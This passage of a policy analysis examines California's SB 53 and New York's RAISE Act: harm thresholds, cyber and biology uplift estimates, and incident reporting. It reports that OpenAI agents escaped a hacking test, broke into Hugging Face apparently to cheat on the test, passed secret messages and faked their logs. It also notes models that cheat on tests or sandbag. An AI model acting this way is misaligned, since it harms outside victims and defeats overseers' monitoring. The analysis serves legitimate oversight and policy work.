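| Legal definition | Covered only if a 1 in 1,000 chance is material | Covered, since a 1 in 10 chance is almost certainly material | Not covered |
| Standard of "thousands of deaths" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
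| Limit of 8 expected deaths a year | Over the limit | Under the limit | Over the limit |

Risk C has the highest expected harm, but the legal definition excludes it because 40 deaths are too few. A developer that tracks only harms to thousands of people would also exclude Risk B, although B is 100 times as likely as Risk A.

An expected-harm rule also has weaknesses. It treats one disaster that kills 10,000 people as equal to 10,000 separate deaths, but many people would pay more to prevent the disaster, which could overwhelm hospitals and emergency services. The rule is also very sensitive to how low probabilities are estimated. If the true chance of Risk A is 1 in 10,000, its expected harm falls from ten deaths a year to one, and there may be no evidence to tell the two probabilities apart for an attack that has never happened.

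*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. That is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no such figure for "material" and don't specify the period over which to measure the probability. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance becomes about 1 in 200 over five years, so a developer that assesses one year at a time may dismiss a risk that would look serious over a model's lifetime. It is also unclear whether a smaller probability is enough when the possible harm is larger. A court could reasonably decide that it is, and Risk A might then be material even though a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths would not be.

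There is a case for leaving the word undefined. Aviation regulators can count flights and component failures, but nobody can check whether the chance of a chemical attack is 1 in 1,000. A fixed limit might also encourage developers to adjust their guesses until they fell just below it. A developer could still state the probability and time period it used. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether a dispute over a threshold is about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

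### Building the estimate

Researchers have often developed scenarios and numerical estimates separately, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Chin, for example, describes how a model's weapons capability could lead to the release of an agent and then to mass injury, but doesn't estimate how likely each stage is.

Murray and colleagues propose a method that combines the two. They argue that current safety frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are a source of risk but not a measure of it. Their risk models have four main parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly harm.

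An attack's chance of success can be estimated by dividing the attack into steps. If an attack needs four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole attack succeeds 1 time in 16. An AI model that made one of those steps certain would double this to 1 in 8. If attackers instead need only one of two independent routes to work, and each has a 30% chance, their overall chance is 51%.

Murray and colleagues tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. They combined types of attacker, target and technique into 560 possible scenarios, then narrowed these by checking which were plausible and which had happened before. They used past cases to estimate the risk without AI. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve estimated probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He objected to all three, but a test of one reviewer is only modest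 evidence that the process catches errors.

The next step is to find a test that can stand in for the model's effect. Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that other researchers accept, that involve the same skills as the scenario, and on which the best models still have clear room to improve. They consider studies comparing people working with and without AI more comprehensive, but these are expensive and quickly go out of date.

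Experts then link the benchmark to the scenario by considering about five tasks of increasing difficulty for each part of the risk model. They might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. A computer draws thousands of combinations from these estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

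The result can be a statement such as "a model that scores above this level would probably add more than $1 billion in expected damage a year", which a developer could compare directly with a limit. But one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of the experts. The language models' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups.

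The method probably underestimates rare, extreme events, which is a more serious limitation for the legal definition. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average outcome, not how much outcomes vary, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately. The method also doesn't account for easier attacks attracting more attackers. If a model performs worse in testing than it could, every estimate that relies on its scores will be too low.

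### Dollar estimates for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) applies this approach to the risks that the leading developers track. It proposes common minimum thresholds so that outsiders can compare companies and check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies could still set stricter ones.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a $10,000 loss from each success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these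 would succeed. The extra harm would be 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year.

Across all ten types, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can buy access to the model. The estimate changes greatly with the form of release:

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can buy access | $67.9 billion |
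| Anyone can buy access, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Safeguards would bring the total below $1 billion only if they cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what open sale would give them. Checking whether they do would require measuring how often vetting fails and how easily users bypass the filters, which a capability test doesn't do.

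These totals can't be compared directly with the legal threshold of more than $1 billion in a single incident, because Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

The paper's figures allow a rough calculation of the risk the law covers. Only two of the ten types of attack have an average loss above $1 billion, and the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of those types a year, or roughly a 1 in 380 chance. Other attacks might occasionally exceed $1 billion. The figures imply an extra 0.35 successful attacks a year through software suppliers, with an average loss of $500 million. If one in ten of those passed $1 billion, the yearly chance would rise to about 1 in 26. Humans would also supervise some of these attacks, which would put them outside the legal definition. A total 68 times the reference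 figure may therefore correspond to a fairly small yearly chance of a qualifying incident, and whether that chance is "material" remains open.

The inputs are also weak, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they based the effects of each form of release on their judgement. For attacks on corporate networks, they use a 60% success rate from a test, but multiplying their estimates for the separate steps gives 8.4%. They assume that AI doesn't help defenders, yet about 73% of the extra harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI probably helps defenders most. If better defences cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain.

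The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Earlier models had never finished the attack, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. With the interval they chose, though, even one success would satisfy this rule. Requiring a minimum completion rate would work better.

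Outsiders can check this threshold more easily than an estimate of expected harm, and it would have applied equally to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result from Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it. The proposal marks a change in what models can do, and the dollar estimates are a reason to take that change seriously, but it doesn't connect a test score to $1 billion in damage.

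### Biology and the laboratory trial

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not produce even a provisional threshold. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. They could not check their estimates against experience because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare.

They suggest that a future threshold might apply when a model roughly doubles the estimated chance of a successful attack, provided that most of the increase comes from the practical stages of acquisition, preparation and delivery. They worry that better planning advice would otherwise trigger the threshold without changing the real risk. But their formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling the chance at any one stage doubles the total. Their condition makes more sense if attackers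 already succeed at the planning stage almost every time, because a model can then add little there.

They acknowledge that their biological scenarios also involve casualties far above the legal threshold. They count only deaths towards that threshold, so a developer that adopted their approach would also need to count serious injuries.

How much a model helps at the practical stages is hard to measure without a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers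 switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The five tasks used a harmless virus to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether participants completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

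Despite that result, AI may still have helped. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

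Hong and colleagues sized their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which could stop a real attacker.

Computer-based tests of similar models gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The study had 57 participants, and its problems required no physical work.

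The difference could change a developer's decision. In the invented toxin example, each group had a 0.1% chance of success without AI. If the developer multiplied that chance by 4.16, the yearly risk of an attack would rise from 1% to about 4%, which is over its 2-point limit. With the laboratory estimate of 1.4, the risk would rise only to about 1.4%, well within the limit. Neither study measured toxin production, so neither figure could show whether the model would exceed the limit, but a developer that relied only on computer-based tests would probably overestimate the model's effect.

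No newer randomised trial in a physical laboratory appears to have been published, so the best evidence of this kind concerns models more than a year old. Companies have tested newer models mainly on written plans and protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 multiplied protocol scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so the apparent rise and fall may be due to chance.

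### Measuring the pace of AI research

Anterola and colleagues don't estimate expected harm for automated AI research, because such research has no single path to harm. They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

They chose this figure to fit the published thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's threshold is five times the usual pace for three months, which adds one year of progress (four extra years of progress per year, for a quarter of a year). Anthropic's is double the usual pace, which also adds one year of progress if it lasts a full year. Because OpenAI's threshold requires faster progress in less time, a shared minimum based on it would be less cautious than one based on Anthropic's.

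Anterola and colleagues tested the idea on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The model scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5 about four months earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, which is below the threshold. A model's score reflects research done before the model existed, and the measure can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers.

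### Harm thresholds or capability thresholds

Harm thresholds make different dangers comparable. A government deciding whether to spend more on preventing cyberattacks or chemical attacks can compare expected casualties and costs, but not scores on a hacking test and a chemistry test. Harm thresholds also account for who can use a model. In the estimates for Mythos Preview, the same capability causes less than $10 million of extra harm a year when only staff can use it and $135.8 billion when anyone can download it.

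Harm thresholds also last longer than benchmarks. The 50-casualty figure doesn't become obsolete when a new model is released, whereas the best models now solve about 93% of the tasks on Cybench, a once-popular hacking benchmark, making it much less useful for comparing them. However, the estimates needed to apply a harm threshold go out of date as attackers, defences and models change. Developers usually make these estimates themselves, despite having a commercial interest in releasing their models, and a few optimistic guesses could put a dangerous model under the limit.

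The main advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test for them before anyone is hurt. This matters most for rare disasters, because developers would have to wait for several to happen before they had enough data on the harm. Outsiders can also repeat a well-designed test without agreeing on an estimate of the number of terrorists.

Critics can reply that a test result depends on how the test is run. On the simulated network attack, models completed up to 59% more steps when testers increased the computing budget tenfold. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The wording of a threshold can also fail to match the danger it is meant to describe. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that many models would already meet a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, and that this reading didn't reflect the risks it was concerned about.

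Harm thresholds and capability thresholds work better together than separately. The harm figure can determine which scenarios a developer must consider, and a capability test can show when the developer needs to act. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already use the two this way, but they don't require developers to publish the probabilities that connect test results to the harm figures. Regulators could ask for these probabilities without imposing a single limit on all developers. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by laws such as SB 53 will eventually replace some of the guesses about cyberattacks. Successful attacks with biological weapons will hopefully remain too rare for reports of them to help, so better laboratory trials are probably the most useful evidence to collect.

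## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition, which AGORA reproduces for California and the New York State Legislature for New York, covers four kinds of event:

1. **Harm from stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
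2. **A realised catastrophic risk.** Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. **Harmful loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

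Illinois's SB 315 has the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's (2026) legal commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by Lawfare. Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that a company must report when nobody has been harmed.

### An order for the tests

A developer should first check that the incident involved a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller foundation models, and the amended RAISE Act doesn't mention them. The check is harder for a model still in training, because both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a company plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes after 8 × 10^25, the company is already a frontier developer, but the model may not yet be a frontier model. An incident can count even if the model hasn't been released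 and everything happened inside the company, since both states' reporting forms must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The developer should then check for injuries. Theft of model weights or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. If a model ignores a shutdown command and the machine it is running breaks a technician's wrist, the developer probably has to report the incident. If the same model destroys $900 million of equipment but hurts nobody, the event does not count as a harmful loss of control, and the damage is too small to count as a realised catastrophic risk.

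An injury can also make an earlier event reportable. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and use them in October in an attack that injures two people. The theft wasn't reportable in March, but it becomes reportable in October because it has resulted in bodily injury. The developer may never learn of the connection, because it can't monitor a stolen copy.

Neither law defines "loss of control". John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, told California lawmakers at a 10 August hearing that the company considers several factors, including whether a model is pursuing its assigned goal and whether humans could contain it (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The first factor could let a company claim that it still controlled a model that pursued its assigned goal by forbidden means. Containment seems the better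 test, because a model pursuing its assigned goal can still injure people.

If the harm is large, the developer should apply the seven questions from the definition of catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether a smaller harm can also count. In the earlier nerve agent example, a release that could have killed hundreds of people killed three. On a narrow reading, this doesn't count, because the risk was that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, and that didn't happen. On a broad reading, it counts because the dangerous event did happen and caused those deaths. Arnold and Llerena take the narrow reading. California's rule of liberal construction favours the broad reading, which would also give the state more warning of a second attempt.

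Even if the incident hurt nobody and destroyed little, the developer still has to check it against the deception clause, which applies only if every condition is met. The clause doesn't cover a model that tricks a stranger into solving a puzzle for it, because the model hasn't deceived its developer. It also doesn't cover a model that gives its developer a false answer about history, because the model hasn't subverted any controls.

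### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main test of this definition so far came in July 2026, when only California's law was in force. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a test environment without general internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to, apparently to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

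Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the intruders had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. Lindsay told the August hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. No source reports an injury, and the financial loss appears to have been far below $1 billion.

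The incident therefore couldn't count as harm from stolen weights, a realised catastrophic risk or a harmful loss of control. OpenAI had to report it only if the deception clause applied.

### What Cal OES decided

At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. He said the state's information came from voluntary public disclosure. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their obligations and was still evaluating the law's thresholds.

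Snow didn't explain which of the four kinds of incident Cal OES had considered. Bauer-Kahan had described the thresholds to him as computing power, spending, 50 people killed or injured, and $1 billion in damage. Her description left out deception, which nobody raised in the exchange. She had earlier said that loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale, although a loss of control that causes a single bodily injury is reportable.

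The statement is therefore good evidence of how Cal OES treated the case but weak evidence of what the law requires. It came more than two weeks before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings from OpenAI's records. It does not bind a court or the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. By September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the break-in, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

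### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

In July, before Cal OES commented, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They found the evidence of deception mixed. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which resembles deceiving the examiner. But they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

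METR's August report supplied some of that evidence. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. People use logs to check what a system did, so faking entries seems a clear example of a deceptive technique.

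OpenAI could still dispute the agent's purpose. If an agent altered a log only to make a test answer look legitimate, it may have been trying to fool the scoring software rather than the company's monitoring. A court would then have to decide whether a scoring system is one of the developer's "controls". Secret messages may not be deceptive either, since agents could use an improvised channel without intending to conceal it. Applying the clause therefore involves asking what each false entry concealed and who relied on that log.

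The law doesn't mention intention, so an assessor can show that a log was false, and that it misled the people or software that checked it, without settling whether the model intended to mislead anyone. After METR's findings, the deception element is probably met, although the July analysis was reasonable on the facts available then.

Whether an incident must be reported can also change as the company learns more. California's deadline starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident, so one that finds falsified logs a month after a break-in should apply the tests again. OpenAI noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but METR and Redwood could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. If agents were already hiding their activity in May, the deception clause might have required a report before the agents harmed another company.

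### The exception for evaluations is narrow

The evaluation exception in California's law applies only to the clause on deception. If a model escapes during a test and injures someone, the developer must report it like any other harmful loss of control. Some news coverage described the exception too broadly. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, including those that cause injury or death.

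Even within the deception clause, the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. For example, a company that builds a fake oversight system to see whether a model will lie to it doesn't have to report the lie. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met because OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to produce a real attack on an outside company.

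OpenAI's best reply would be that hacking consists largely of getting past controls, so a test that encourages hacking also invites a model to get past the tester's controls, but that stretches the wording. The company had asked the models to defeat the defences in the exercise, not the ones that kept them inside it. If any hacking test qualified for the exception, developers wouldn't have to report deception in the tests where a dangerous model is most likely to attempt it.

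The exception is sensible because, without it, a developer might have to report its own successful experiments, and the companies that looked hardest for deception would file the most reports.

### Did the incident show materially increased risk?

Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest element to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of killing dozens of people. They also pointed out that most improvements in AI increase what a model could do if it misbehaved. If greater ability were enough, almost every new model would meet the test.

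Several facts point the other way. The definition of catastrophic risk lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, and this incident involved both. Hundreds of agents cooperated without human direction and attacked an uninvolved company only to do better on a test. Agents with an equally narrow aim could do much more damage if they attacked a hospital or a payments company.

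The laws also don't specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased. The natural choice is the developer's own estimate before the incident. Suppose, for illustration, that a company had put the yearly chance of an unsupervised attack causing more than $1 billion in damage at 1 in 1,000, then raised it to 1 in 200 after an incident. That fivefold increase would be hard to dismiss as immaterial. But a company that already thought the risk was high could claim that the incident didn't change its estimate, so the most worried developers could end up reporting the least.

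An alternative is to compare the model with one that has the same abilities but doesn't deceive its developer. On this view, deception adds to the danger because it delays the people who could stop an attack. This fits the legislature's finding in SB 53 that timely reports help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. But nearly all such deception would then increase risk, and courts are usually reluctant to read a condition in a way that gives it little effect.

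Based on the evidence published by the end of August, OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it didn't need to report, but only on this last element. Filing would have been safer. A report needs only the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

Having to explain why an incident qualifies may discourage companies from reporting. A developer that does so is stating in writing that its model has demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could later use that statement. Cal OES could reduce the problem by accepting reports from companies that are unsure whether the definition applies. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can already submit critical safety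 incidents confidentially through its portal, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### How the original RAISE Act would have treated it

New York's December 2025 text had a broader trigger, called a "safety incident". The version printed by the New York State Senate covers any known case of critical harm. It also covers four kinds of lesser event, if they provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

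- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, escape, malicious use or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

The Hugging Face break-in fits at least two of these descriptions. The agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and the controls that should have contained them failed. The only serious question for an assessor would be whether the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The assessor wouldn't have to prove deception or consider why OpenAI was running the evaluation.

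That question resembles the last element of the current test, but it sets a lower bar because the increase needn't be "material". GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, so OpenAI would probably have had to report even if the duty covered only released models. A lawyer might have argued for that limit because the surrounding section mostly concerns deployment.

This result is hypothetical because New York had replaced that text by July. When New York adopted California's wording, it lost a trigger that would probably have covered the first major incident of this kind. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would also have covered the break-in.

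The broader wording would have forced companies to judge repeatedly whether small failures were evidence of large risks, because even a chatbot that books the wrong flight is doing something its user didn't request.

### A Critical rating is not a critical incident

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical cyber rating in September 2026. The rating concerns what the model can do, so it calls for stronger safeguards even if Astra has never attacked anyone or misled its developer.

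The rating alone didn't create a critical safety incident under SB 53, because it concerned what the model could do rather than something that had happened. A less capable model could cause a reportable incident by escaping control and injuring one person, even if the company had no incident to report for a model at its highest danger level.

A high rating can still be evidence that an incident must be reported. If a model deceives its developer, the deception is more likely to show materially increased catastrophic risk when the developer has already found that the model can attack well-defended systems unaided than when the model is weak. The developer should therefore consider its test results when assessing the incident. It should also describe the risk consistently in any published framework rating and in what it tells the state.

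### Similar incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the models hadn't broken out of anything. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, and the targets' names resembled those in the exercise. She said the models believed they were still in the exercise.

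Those cases fit the deception clause much less well than the break-in at Hugging Face does. If the models thought they were doing the assigned exercise and hid nothing, they didn't deceive Anthropic. Guru also said one of the models wasn't a frontier model, so SB 53 would at most have encouraged a report about it. The outside organisations still had an intruder in their systems, which suggests deception is a poor measure of how much a victim or regulator needs to know.

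Meta disclosed a comparable incident around the same time. Days earlier, in July, KQED had warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers didn't prove that they had had no such incidents. In September, Mission Local, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't previously disclosed. Voluntary disclosure produces some information, but each company chooses what to publish and when.

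### Proposals to change the trigger

Arnold and Llerena propose reporting theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Deception would be enough to trigger a report but no longer necessary. More generally, they would base the duty to report on what is most likely to change the government's understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber abilities, and security failures. They argue that a law shouldn't require a company to know whether an event was dangerous before reporting it, because the purpose of a report is to find that out.

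They would also ask for more detail, because a short statement wouldn't reveal how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings. State agencies would need the power to write rules and investigate. To limit the burden, companies could send a simple notice first and a full account later, and combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports.

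The number of reports would depend on how the duty is worded. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every unexpected attempt could overwhelm a small office. Unauthorised entry into someone else's systems seems much rarer. Anthropic's three cases came to about 1 in every 47,000 logs. That figure is from one company's tests and may miss incidents, but it suggests that requiring reports only for real intrusions would produce a manageable number.

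OpenAI made its own proposal on 21 August, asking for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor the models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

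A duty to monitor for serious incidents doesn't by itself create a duty to report them, so an amendment would have to state both. The table applies OpenAI's wording as if it were a reporting trigger and compares it with the two legal definitions. It assumes each event involves a frontier model.

| Event | Current definition | Original RAISE Act | OpenAI's August wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not covered |
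| A model escapes control and one technician breaks a wrist | Reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not covered |
| Agents leave a hacking test, fake their logs and break into another company | Arguable | Probably reportable | Covered |
| A test is connected to the internet by mistake, and a model enters a real company's systems without hiding it | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Covered |
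| A model hides that it has disabled its developer's monitoring; no outsider is affected | Reportable if it shows materially increased risk | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not covered |
| A model lies to its developer in a test designed to see whether it will | Not reportable | Possibly reportable | Not covered |

OpenAI's wording would remove the need to argue about deception when a model has attacked an outsider. It would work badly as a replacement for the current definition because it leaves out sabotage inside the developer's own systems, which may come before an attack on anyone else. Adding it as a fifth kind of incident would avoid this problem. The words "could bypass" would also need limits, since a model that completes an ordinary security exercise has shown that it could bypass somebody's controls.

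Some critics question OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, said monitoring and security costs could protect established firms from smaller competitors, although he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. Lawmakers could partly address this objection by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would still have its existing duty to report incidents, but would not have to build an expensive monitoring system.

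A Cal OES spokesperson defended a narrower approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair objection to a proposal that would cover every stolen password at an AI company, but not to the more limited proposals, under which a company would report an attack that its own model carried out.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (4 September 2026) reported that Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws had asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. The lawmakers presented the agreement as a response to the speed of events, not a substitute for legislation, and it wouldn't change what a company must report.

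Neither California nor New York appears to have enacted an amendment to the four kinds of incident by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Newsom's office told Mission Local in September that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. But the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover this definition either, so a lawmaker would have to introduce a bill to change it. In New York, DIGIT could recommend a change or perhaps clarify "deceptive techniques" by rule.

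If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its original bar on "new" state obligations, a broader reporting trigger adopted in 2027 would be easier to challenge than the definition already in force.

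## Judging whether a developer has kept to its framework

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a large frontier developer to comply with the frontier AI framework it has published. Breaking the framework is itself a violation, even if nobody is hurt and the developer has no incident to report. The 50-person figure determines which dangers the framework has to address. Once the framework is public, an assessor checks the developer's conduct against its own categories, thresholds and promised safeguards.

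Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models after the same internal tests. Company A promised in its framework that an outside laboratory would test every model before release, while Company B promised only an internal review. Company A has broken its framework and Company B hasn't. Company B may still have complied with its framework even if its model later helps someone kill 60 people.

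### Checking conduct against the text

An assessor first needs the text that applied on the day in question. Some developers keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the document they name for SB 53, so a company's best-known policy may not be the binding one. If a company released a model on 10 May and published a looser framework on 1 June, the assessor should judge the release by the version in force on 10 May. Saving a dated copy of every version helps, because neither law requires companies to keep old versions online.

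The next task is to list the promises in the text, noting what triggers each one, what the company must then do, by when, and who decides. Some will be optional. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause doesn't break its promise by carrying on. The assessor should still record the phrase, because it shows which safeguard the company is free to skip.

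The assessor then compares the list with the transparency report for the model, which is often a system card. According to the California text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. If the framework promises outside testing and the system card doesn't mention any, the assessor has reason to investigate but hasn't yet established a violation, because the summary may be incomplete or the company may have described the test in a confidential filing on internal use.

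The hardest part is usually finding out whether a safeguard was in place. The National Law Review guide advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment and to keep evaluations, mitigation records, approvals and the evidence behind public statements. An internal auditor can ask for these records, but outsiders mostly have to rely on independent tests, disclosures after incidents and employees who come forward. California protects employees who tell the Attorney General that their company has violated SB 53, even if the violation poses no immediate danger.

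A developer may also have a safeguard in place that is weak. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If a framework promises "monitoring", the assessor should ask who or what does it, how much of the model's activity it covers and how quickly it raises an alert.

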